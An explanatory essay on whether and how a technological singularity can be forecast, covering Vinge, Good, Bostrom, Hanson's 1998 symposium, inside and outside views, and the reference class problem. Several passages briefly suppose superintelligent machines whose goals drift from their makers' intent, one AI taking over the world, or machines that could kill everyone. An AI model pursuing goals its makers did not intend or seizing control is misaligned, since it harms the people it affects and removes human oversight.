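# Forecasting when a technological singularity is possible

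## What are a technological singularity and a forecasting baseline?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change far faster than any before it. Most people who expect one think it would result from machines more intelligent than people. A forecasting baseline is the forecast someone makes before looking at the details of a case, for instance by checking how often similar things have happened. A singularity would be very unlike the past, so it is unclear how far to trust a baseline drawn from the past when forecasting one.

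Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, from accelerating growth to an infinite rate of progress, which few if any writers find plausible. Sandberg also complained that the name misleads some people into assuming that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical infinity and dismissing the idea as unphysical.

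### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/(1 − t) is smooth for every t below 1, and takes the values 2, 10 and 100 at t = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, but it has no value at t = 1. A function can also have a singularity without going to infinity. A graph of each number's distance from zero falls steadily between −5 and 0, then turns a sharp corner and climbs. Someone looking at only the left half of the graph would see no sign of the corner. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did the most to spread the term, and he used it in this broader sense. In a talk, Vinge (2005) described a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, and where nothing need become infinite.

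An early use of "singularity" to describe human history appears in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of them chose the word, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

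The same obituary describes how von Neumann forecast politics. He knew history in great detail and extended it forward by what Ulam called "a sort of analytic continuation", after a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was defined. According to Ulam, most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards proved wrong. Analytic continuation cannot reach a singular point, so this method would fail at the singularity the obituary also mentions.

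I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed a mechanism for a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century.

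The speed of the loop depends on how strongly each round contributes to the next. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, quantified this in a 1985 model that Sandberg reviews. The model begins when machines reach roughly human ability. From then on, money spent on AI enlarges the effective community of computer scientists, which includes both humans and machines. The larger that community, the faster computing power per dollar doubles, starting from a doubling time of four years. If a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, the modelled community becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of the spending, this takes a little over 21 years, and the community grows by only about one per cent in the first year, so a trend line through that year would not reveal the later acceleration. Since no real community can become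 infinite, models like this stop applying at some point before the date they predict, but they may describe the growth leading up to it well enough.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) combined Ulam's term with Good's mechanism. He listed computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain as four routes to superhuman intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* quotes his earlier remark, made as a novelist, that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

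### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, collected the results. One came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity and Predictability*, pointed out that the word could refer to at least three distinct things:

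- Verticality: a time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of artificial intelligence beyond the human level.
- Unpredictability: a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but some could be true without the others. Bostrom gave the example of mature nanotechnology, machinery that can assemble almost anything from molecules. If it arrived without superintelligence, progress would be very fast by present standards, but it would take several years before most goods were made that way, because people would still have to design them. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might change some important things very quickly and leave others, such as the physical Earth, largely unchanged.

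A person can also accept Verticality and Superintelligence but reject Unpredictability. Speed alone does not make something unpredictable. A falling stone accelerates, but its position is easy to calculate. Bostrom was "not at all sure" that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two claims were true, and thought it unfortunate that some people had included it in the definition. Vinge also softened the claim in a message that Hanson forwarded as *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), saying only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable".

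The claims create different problems for forecasters. If progress becomes nearly vertical, trend lines based on the earlier pace will be wrong. If machines become superintelligent, forecasters will have no precedents, since no earlier case involved minds better than human ones. If the singularity is unpredictable, every forecasting method will fail, including a careful model of how the machines work. Defining a technological singularity as a period of very fast change, usually caused by superhuman machines, leaves open whether it can be predicted.

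### Three kinds of baseline

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among similar past cases, which are called the reference class. If a bus ran late on 4 of the last 40 weekday mornings, the base rate is 10 per cent, which is a sensible first forecast for tomorrow. A different reference class can give a different forecast. Suppose 8 of those mornings were rainy and the bus ran late on 3 of them. If rain is due tomorrow, the rainy mornings are a closer match, but a rate based on only eight cases is less reliable. For an event without clear precedents, people can disagree about the reference class more than about anything else.

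Trend extrapolation assumes that a past rate of change will continue. For example, a child who has grown six centimetres a year for the last four years will probably grow about six more in the next year.

The third kind of baseline is a no-change forecast, which uses the latest observation as the prediction. A traveller who will need foreign currency next month, and who has no special knowledge of the market, can do little better than assume today's exchange rate. The traveller doesn't have to believe the rate will stay the same, because the forecast is reasonable as long as they can't tell which way it will move. The encyclopedia entry *What Can Be Forecast?* contrasts exchange rates with the time of tomorrow's sunrise, which anyone can look up to the minute. The two differ in how well people understand the causes and how much variation those causes leave unexplained.

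### Inside and outside views

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the classic argument for starting from a baseline, even when much is known about the case at hand. They distinguished evidence about the particular case from evidence about the distribution of outcomes in similar cases, and argued that people, including experts, rely far too heavily on the first. Their best-known example is the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they have seen many such projects run late and even when they are penalized for underestimating.

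Kahneman's own experience illustrates the fallacy. He was writing a textbook with a team and asked each member to estimate privately when they would finish the draft. Kahneman recalled in McKinsey Quarterly that the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour, how similar teams had fared. According to Collins in *The outside view*, Seymour replied that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average, although moments earlier his own estimate had been in line with everyone else's. The book took eight years to finish, and nobody ever used it.

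The team had taken the inside view, forecasting from a model of how the present case works, including its chapters, authors and pace. Seymour's second answer took the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases and setting aside the details of the present one. Kahneman and Tversky wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach in 1977. The phrase "inside view" appears in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which Kahneman published with Dan Lovallo in 1993.

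Inside views of plans go wrong partly because planners leave out delays that each look unlikely but together add up. If a project has twenty independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to run on time, the chance that all of them will is only 36 per cent. A forecaster using the outside view doesn't need to list possible delays, because the record of similar projects already includes their effects.

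Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the details away. They wanted the forecast to sit between the class average and the value that the details suggest, closer to the average when the details are a poor guide. In its simplest form:

forecast = average + r × (impression − average)

Here r runs from 0, when past impressions did not predict outcomes at all, to 1, when they predicted them perfectly. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 5,000 copies on average, and an editor's impression is that a manuscript of that type will sell 25,000. If r is 0.3, the editor should forecast 11,000.

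Arguments for an intelligence explosion are inside views. Good reasoned from what a very capable machine would be able to do, with no record of earlier explosions to consult. The planning fallacy is a reason to distrust such reasoning, especially when many steps must all go right. But correcting for the fallacy requires a record of similar cases, and Kahneman and Tversky admitted that some problems hardly have one. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks such directly relevant data. Forecasters can sometimes get around this by predicting a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which two novel technologies exceed their budgets may be comparable even if their costs are not.

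### The assumption under every baseline

Every baseline assumes that the process that produced the past cases will also produce the next one. *What can be forecast?*, a section of a textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, describes this as assuming that the way things are changing will continue. Prices, for example, can fluctuate as long as they keep fluctuating in the same way. Seymour's figures were useful because committees were still writing textbooks the way they always had.

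World population shows what happens when the process changes. From 1960 onwards several researchers reported that the historical figures fitted a simple curve, as Sandberg recounts:

N = C/(T − t)

N is the population, t the year, C a constant and T a fixed date in the future. The population doubles each time the number of years left until T halves, so it doubles between 100 and 50 years before T, again by 25 years before, and again by 12.5. The formula gives an infinite population at T. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who published the 1960 fit, put T in November 2026. The curve had a plausible mechanism, in which more people meant more inventors, better technology raised output, and higher output fed more people.

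After about 1970 the population no longer followed the curve. One explanation, which Sandberg takes from the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, is that families began having fewer children and investing more in each. Output kept rising, but it no longer led to extra births. World population reached eight billion in late 2022, four years before the curve reaches infinity, and its growth rate was falling.

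Nothing in the formula showed that this would happen. To foresee it, a forecaster had to take an inside view by looking at how families were behaving. The trend pointed to a singularity, but the change in the process prevented it by slowing growth, so a broken baseline is not by itself evidence that growth will speed up. Not every population baseline failed. Someone who forecast each year's total by adding the previous year's increase to the latest total would have stayed very close throughout the 1970s, while the curve went badly wrong over fifty years.

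### Calibration and epistemic rationality

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. According to the forum LessWrong, most people are overconfident, and events they call 99 per cent certain often happen much less than 99 per cent of the time. Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and a singularity would provide at most one.

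Epistemic rationality means forming accurate beliefs and holding them with the right confidence. LessWrong's advice is to ask what one expects to happen rather than what one believes. Two people who are certain, one of a singularity by 2040 and the other that there will never be one, expect very different things to happen in the coming decades, and at least one of them is badly mistaken.

That leaves three questions. Are baselines still informative when the process behind them may be about to change? How should people weigh the confident errors they could make about the coming century, both expecting a singularity that never arrives and dismissing one that does? And does the possibility of a singularity make an accurate belief more or less valuable?

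## Can anything be predicted about the world after a singularity?

Vinge thought people could not foresee what would happen after a singularity, because minds far beyond their own would shape events. He told Wired magazine that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" (Kelly 1995, *Singular Visionary*). If he was right, neither baselines nor inside views could predict what comes after. Several contributors to Hanson's 1998 symposium thought he had overstated his case.

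### The argument for an opaque wall

Vinge first encountered this problem as a novelist. He had written a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence was artificially boosted, and wanted to write another about the first person to get the same treatment. The editor John Campbell rejected an attempt at something similar with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The *Vingean uncertainty* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI theory, opens with Vinge's account of this. By 1993 Vinge thought that every writer of technically careful science fiction faced "an opaque wall across the future".

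One of the three parts of Vinge's argument is about speed. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which tests changes on real bodies over many generations. People can test a plan in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected another change of the same size from machines that run such tests much faster than people can.

Vinge also thought that people would be as unable to understand the world after a singularity as a goldfish is to understand ours. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge remarked that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing. In an interview with Wired (2012), he contrasted explaining today's world to a goldfish, which can't learn the facts at all, with explaining it to Mark Twain, who lacked them but could have learned them.

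Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. That could make prediction harder, because most forecasts about people assume separate individuals with fairly stable interests. An election forecast, for example, estimates how many people will vote for each candidate, and it's unclear what that number would mean if voters could merge.

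Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave the symposium a more general version. When people imagine a changed world, he argued, they change one thing and keep their default assumptions about everything else. Those assumptions summarize observations of a world shaped by evolution, the behaviour of matter at everyday scales, and the strategic situation of mortal beings. Yudkowsky thought that none of these would go on operating as before. For example, someone who assumes that parents will still care for their children is relying on an instinct that evolution produced and that a redesigned mind might lack. He therefore proposed accepting an argument about life after a singularity only if someone could program it into an AI that starts with no assumptions.

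Yudkowsky's argument, if sound, would invalidate every baseline. But he didn't stick to it himself, and in the same piece he made fairly specific forecasts about the world after a singularity. He predicted that human bodies and society would disappear, and he imagined the Earth and Sun reshaped into computing elements.

### Objections to giving up

Bostrom called Unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot know what the world will be like after a singularity, not just that they don't know now. He added that anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not tell which present actions would help.

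This doesn't refute Vinge, since a discouraging claim can still be true, but it does show that nobody can consistently accept the claim in full and also recommend precautions. Vinge came close to doing both. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions, although the right nudge might not be clear. Choosing a nudge takes very little foresight. It is enough to know that one action gives a 51 per cent chance of a good outcome and another gives 50 per cent, but Unpredictability rules out knowing even that.

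Sandberg complained that many discussions simply stop at "we cannot predict anything", much as a religious discussion might stop at the will of God. Hanson repeated the complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyse what came next. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation, and that if the change came slowly it would be "a matter of life and death" to engage in it. Sandberg's complaint, like Bostrom's, is about how believing that nothing can be predicted affects people, and it leaves open whether that belief is true. The complaint is sound advice about method, because if some statements about the world after a singularity can be defended, people have to look for them to find them.

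### Are people like goldfish?

Hanson disputed the goldfish analogy. He argued that goldfish can't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because they are a certain distance down a scale of intelligence. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and narrow ones. People are general systems, so they should be able to understand a more capable mind at least in outline. Groups of people also manage things that no single member understands. Hanson thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

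Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept the strong claim as an intuition but defended only the milder claim that progress would become less understandable. He had also come to find a tamer picture of superhuman minds more plausible, in which the self-aware part might be no deeper than a person but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition from the parts beneath it. In the email discussion that followed, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

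But in a later interview with the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge still called the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

Hanson's reply works better against the claim that nobody could ever understand the world after a singularity than against the claim that nobody can foresee it. One difficulty with foreseeing it is time. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, argued that a person is in effect a general-purpose computer, so a superhuman mind would differ from a human one only as a large, fast computer differs from a small, slow one. But that difference can be enormous in practice. Someone who follows one step of a calculation every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to follow what a machine does in one second at a billion steps per second. The other difficulty is that people today have nobody to explain the new ideas to them.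 Hanson pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious study. This shows that people can take up a new idea quickly once someone has thought of it, but a forecaster needs the idea before then.

In the email discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that people might be like ants to superhuman minds and still predict some of their behaviour without understanding them. He observed that insects cope with people quite well. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people who might try to catch it, and lice and cockroaches have thrived in human company. None of them understands anything about human society, but their instincts contain a crude model of the world that is right about the few things that matter to them.

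This is a good answer to the goldfish analogy, but insects acquired their instincts over a very long time, as individuals with worse instincts died. That history in effect gives them a base rate, which people would lack when facing superhuman minds. The instincts also fail when people do something new. Fleeing from large shapes doesn't protect a butterfly from insecticide.

Vinge himself told Orban that his claim might be a "moot point" if people became smarter along the way. He recalled a 1982 conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected it to feel smooth. Alexander Chislenko made a similar point in the symposium, preferring the phrase "concept horizon" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. He thought most people had already lost sight of where civilization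 was going. These points don't help a forecaster who has to make a prediction now, with their current intelligence.

### Predicting, understanding and imagining

Part of the disagreement comes from treating prediction, understanding and imagination as one ability. Predicting means saying how probable various outcomes are, understanding means knowing how something works, and imagining means picturing what it would be like.

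Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued that a prediction requires only unequal probabilities for different possible futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. Ruling out some futures is therefore also a way of predicting. If a forecaster starts with ten equally probable futures and can exclude four, the probability of each of the other six rises from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent.

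Nielsen's standard is so easy to meet that a prediction can satisfy it without being useful. Someone who can exclude only time travel has made a prediction in his sense, but has told a government or a family nothing they can use. Whether a forecast meets the standard also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possible futures. For example, a forecaster who splits "people survive" into nine varieties, and gives each of them the same probability as "people die out", has made survival 90 per cent likely without learning anything.

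Predicting and understanding can each occur without the other. Finney's butterfly predicts without understanding. Twain could have understood an explanation of a mobile phone, but that doesn't mean he could have forecast one. The research group AI Impacts points to chaotic systems, in which a small initial uncertainty grows until it swamps a detailed forecast, and even perfect knowledge of the laws doesn't prevent this. The statistics of the motion are often still predictable.

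People can predict an outcome without being able to imagine it. Bostrom considered a future in which superintelligent machines fill space with as much pleasure as possible. Someone could predict this without knowing what such intense pleasure would feel like. Bostrom accepted that people might be as unable to imagine it as goldfish, but this would not stop them from predicting much of what the machines did. Campbell's rejection letter was also about imagination. A novelist has to show what a superhuman character thinks from one moment to the next, which is far more than a forecaster needs.

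Scenarios that are too detailed to be probable can still be useful. Mitchell Porter suggested listing the assumptions on which singularity stories differ and making a grid with one axis for each, so that every empty cell would show a kind of future nobody had thought through. Vinge compared two scenarios to find early signs of each. In one, software remained a branch of engineering with fully predictable programs, large projects kept failing because they were too complex, and no singularity came. In the other, designers of very large systems turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems were best described in biological terms. Neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain and which designers train instead of programming line by line, came to dominate AI research in the 2010s. The second scenario was therefore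 a good forecast, but it was about the approach to a singularity, which is easier to foresee than what comes after.

### What no intelligence can do

The firmest predictions about the world after a singularity are about what will still be impossible. Nielsen gave the example of signals that travel faster than light. According to relativity, anyone who could send one could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this is possible and there are good reasons to think it isn't, so very probably no machine, however intelligent, could send messages faster than light.

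He also showed that people can discover new limits without new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts of quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s.

Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of a circuit, which is a network of simple logical operations, from a short description of it. A description of a few hundred symbols can specify a circuit with 2^100 operations, or about 10^30. A machine that performed a billion billion operations per second would need about 40,000 years to work through them. There is a proof that no program on an ordinary computer, however intelligent, can avoid this kind of growth for every description.

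Chaos limits how far ahead even superhuman minds with far better instruments could predict details. Suppose that the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

Vinge recalled suggesting that any goal people could state and objectively measure would be attainable after a singularity, and he agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. Limits also pass Yudkowsky's test, since they don't depend on human habits or evolution.

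However, these constraints mostly rule out things far from anything people worry about, and Nielsen himself called them "arguably not so interesting". The laws of physics prevent a machine from sending messages into the past, but they allow it to cure every disease or to kill everyone. A forecaster can't say which of those two is more likely without knowing something about what the machines will be trying to do.

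### Predicting the result without the moves

Vinge argues that people can't predict the choices of superhuman minds and that those choices will shape events, so people can't predict the events either. In later work, Yudkowsky accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion.

His usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves without a machine's help. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would succeed. Arbital's name for this is Vingean uncertainty. As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

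A person can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose a novice is playing Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. The novice has no idea which it will choose and gives each a 5 per cent chance, and these probabilities are well calibrated. RandomBlue picks its move at random using the novice's probabilities. The novice's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the novice should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

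A surprising move should also change the novice's expectations in opposite directions, depending on which program made it. If Deep Blue makes a move that the novice thought very unlikely, the move is probably better than the novice realized, and the novice's prospects are worse than they seemed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a bad move picked by chance, and the novice's prospects are better. Because the novice can't calculate how every possible game would continue, knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win adds information that the list of probabilities leaves out.

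The same is true outside chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any individual turn, and twenty junctions with three choices at each allow about 3.5 billion sequences of turns, but he can be confident that the car will reach the airport. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

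This refutes the claim that minds better than human ones must be unpredictable in every respect. But it helps forecasters less than the chess example suggests, because chess has features that the world after a singularity might lack. In chess, everyone knows what both players want, only three results are possible, and the program can't act outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A superhuman mind acting in the world would not be limited to a fixed list of moves.

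An observer who can't predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win, but only if it is much stronger than its opponent. If the two programs are equally strong, the observer can only estimate the odds from how often such games end in a win or a draw. A world with several rival superhuman minds might be unpredictable in the same way.

### Can the makers' values be used to predict?

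Forecasters who wanted to apply Yudkowsky's method would need to know the goals of superhuman machines. Bostrom had suggested in 1998 that they could predict these goals by working out what the most influential people will value when they build the first superintelligence. The people who build it should be able to influence its values, and its technology will let it reshape the world to match. Bostrom compared each plausible value to a track. Once the world started down one, it would continue until it reached the state that best satisfied that value.

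Bostrom recognized that even someone who knew the machines would maximize pleasure might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would produce the most of it. A bigger problem is that the method assumes the makers can give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might fail, but only if they made a serious mistake.

A forecast based on what the makers want can't be more reliable than the makers are at instilling their values in the machine. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent sure who will build the machine and what they will want from it. If the makers succeed in instilling their values 95 per cent of the time, the forecast has about a 76 per cent chance of being right. If they succeed half the time, it has about a 40 per cent chance, and studying the makers reveals very little about what happens if they fail.

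Writers in the 1990s already argued that it would be hard to instil the makers' values in a machine. Vinge thought that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. Yudkowsky warned that the terms of a goal could change their meaning inside the machine, so an instruction to serve humans would give no protection if the machine came to count robots as humans. He wanted designers to impose no fixed goals and let the machine work out what is good, which he expected a superintelligence to do better than people. Under that approach, the makers' values would not predict the outcome either. Bostrom rejected Yudkowsky's expectation and thought a superintelligence could be devoted to turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. If he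 was right, greater intelligence would not correct a mistake in the machine's goal, and forecasters can use the makers' values to predict the outcome only if they have separate evidence that the makers can instil them.

A few predictions don't depend on a superintelligent machine's final goal. In an example on Arbital, people find a huge alien machine. From its superconducting cables they could infer that it moves electrical energy efficiently, even without knowing what the energy is for. Many different goals call for the same means, so an observer may be surer of a mind's strategies than of its goals. Vinge had supposed that advanced civilizations might be too strange for people to interact with, but Bostrom predicted one such strategy when he said that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Astronomers have seen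 no such sphere, perhaps because no superintelligence has arisen close enough or because Bostrom left something out.

Competition might also make goals less important for prediction. Bostrom thought that if there were several independent superintelligences, forecasters could use economics to predict some of their behaviour, because a mind that wasted its resources would fall behind its rivals whatever it wanted. Yudkowsky doubted that there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one separate agent. His doubt about limited resources was weak, because a star gives out a finite amount of energy. He may have been right about the number of agents, and Bostrom also suspected that there might be only one. Forecasts based on incentives therefore hold only if there are rivals, and the forecaster has to estimate the likelihood of that separately.

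### Dates, institutions and ordinary life

The symposium's contributors disagreed most about how fast the transition would happen. Yudkowsky thought that once a machine began to improve itself, the whole process could take a fraction of a second. Vinge told Orban that he found a transition of about a hundred hours plausible, though most of his friends did not. The philosopher Max More expected large gains in intelligence to take years, decades or even centuries, because a very fast thinker would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and organizations. Physics alone allows nearly all of these estimates, since light could circle the Earth in about an eighth of a second. Hanson looked to the history of economic growth for a narrower range.

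Institutions are even harder to predict. A forecaster may be fairly confident that a superhuman mind will want energy but have no idea whether there will be courts. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and noted that such forecasts are difficult even for existing societies. Institutions also depend on the kinds of facts that Vinge and Yudkowsky expected to change. For example, pension schemes depend on people ageing at a known rate, and courts depend on the person who signs a contract being the same person who is held to it later.

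A singularity might leave some parts of human life as predictable as before, however. Nielsen pointed out that people and bacteria both have a claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Superintelligent machines might likewise take over a niche that people don't occupy. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that such machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, although he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans would stay behind. If the machines kept to a separate niche, records of birth rates or rainfall would remain as good a baseline for forecasts as before, provided that the machines didn't affect what causes births and rain.

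## Which past events should a singularity be compared with?

Anyone who wants a base rate for a singularity has to decide which past events it resembles. Writers have compared it with religious prophecies, the spread of farming, the origin of life and the arrival of humans among other animals, and the comparisons lead to very different forecasts. Philosophers and statisticians have long studied the same problem in more ordinary cases.

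### The reference class problem

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, describe a philosophers' puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only ten paid. Ten attendees were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred, who attended, is both a Canadian and a scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99 per cent if he is treated as a typical attendee, 33 per cent if as a typical Canadian and 10 per cent if as a typical scout.

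The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable data. No other Canadian scout was at the rodeo, so there is no data for Alfred's narrowest class, and Reichenbach's advice doesn't settle whether to use the data on Canadians or on scouts. In this case, the exact counts show that Alfred paid, without any need for frequencies. If he hadn't, the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. Someone who knew the counts only roughly couldn't make this deduction.

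Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main definitions of probability have versions of the problem, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it affected only those who define a probability as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that a doctor who calls a probability a degree of belief still has to work out which facts about other patients should constrain it.

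Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many forecasts. Suppose two computer models predict which of a hospital's patients will soon be readmitted, and the models disagree about thousands of patients. Researchers can use what happened to those patients to correct at least one of the models. But this doesn't help with a single forecast about one patient, and a forecast of a singularity is also a single forecast.

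### Failed prophecies or jumps in growth?

In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, the LessWrong writer taw (2010) classed belief in a singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Taw argued that a singularity is very improbable because this class is huge and none of the beliefs in it have come true. Taw also challenged readers to find a convincing class in which a singularity was likely.

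One weakness of taw's argument is that its reference class consists of beliefs, while the question is about an event. A long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to distrust prophets, but it is weaker evidence about whether new worlds arrive. Some have, since farming and industry both transformed human life. When readers brought up past changes, taw replied that they had been slow and gradual. That may be fair, but excluding them also helps keep the success rate at zero.

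Yudkowsky summed up taw's rule as "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time" and asked what it would have implied about the Wright brothers. Another reader, patrissimo, objected that Yudkowsky was picking out the rare occasions when something new did happen and ignoring all the others. Both were right, because someone who always bets against novelty will usually win but can't tell a promising invention from a hopeless one. In 1900 nobody had built a working aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine, but people had good reason to rate the aeroplane's chances higher, because birds fly and physics gave independent grounds for thinking perpetual motion impossible.

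Hanson had already proposed a different class in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compared a singularity with four earlier jumps to a faster rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that another jump was perhaps overdue, and that the economy would then double in between a week and a month. He noticed that those who started each jump seemed to have gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than those who started the one before, partly because people had become better at sharing information. He therefore thought it unlikely that a single AI in a basement would take over the world.

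Hanson's class contains events, so it avoids the main weakness of taw's, but it has only four members, and that number is open to dispute. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, a post from the same debate, thought that anyone who looked closely could find many more such shifts, such as the evolution of multicellular life. Adding them would change the typical gap between shifts, and therefore whether the next one is overdue.

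Hanson expected people to object that the next singularity would be an exception. He compared this objection with the dotcom-era claim that the old economic rules no longer applied.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky replied to both of them in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, where he called the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". He showed that he could easily join in by comparing self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the change from evolution to human design. From that class, one would conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking far too cautious. He had made a similar move in the comments on taw's post, adding "PONG" after he assigned taw's scepticism to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past and gave that class a success rate of zero as well.

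He also pointed out that whatever happens, people will be able to name a class of past events that fits. If one AI rapidly outgrows everything else, they will compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will compare it to the start of farming, and if nothing happens, to the prophecies in the Book of Daniel. A comparison that people can choose only after they know the outcome is useless for forecasting it.

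Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well in some cases. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just gave a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past. Yudkowsky compared such cases to drawing balls from a barrel. A forecaster can learn a lot about the next draw from earlier ones because all the balls come from the same barrel. He saw no reason to think that farming and self-improving AI come from the same barrel.

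One of taw's readers, Larks, gave examples of the outside view working over decades. People had repeatedly feared that a shortage of coal, food or oil would end economic growth, but growth had continued at 2 to 3 per cent a year. Yudkowsky answered that these examples might be cherry-picked, and he listed cases in which things had not turned out the same as last time, including nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing. Neither had a systematic count of long-range forecasts, so their examples don't show how often the outside view works.

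Hanson gave his best defence of such comparisons in a 2008 discussion on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that they become less useful as the things compared become less alike, but he saw no sharp point at which they become worthless. In his view, two things need only share a useful abstraction to be compared, and in social science such abstractions often leave out detailed causes. Economists, for example, can compare the growth of two countries that make completely different goods.

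Yudkowsky listed four features of an intelligence explosion, any one of which he thought would make it impossible to predict its doubling time from past growth:

- machines that can improve every part of themselves
- thought at the speed of transistors
- manufacturing at the scale of molecules
- minds that can build other minds with chosen motives

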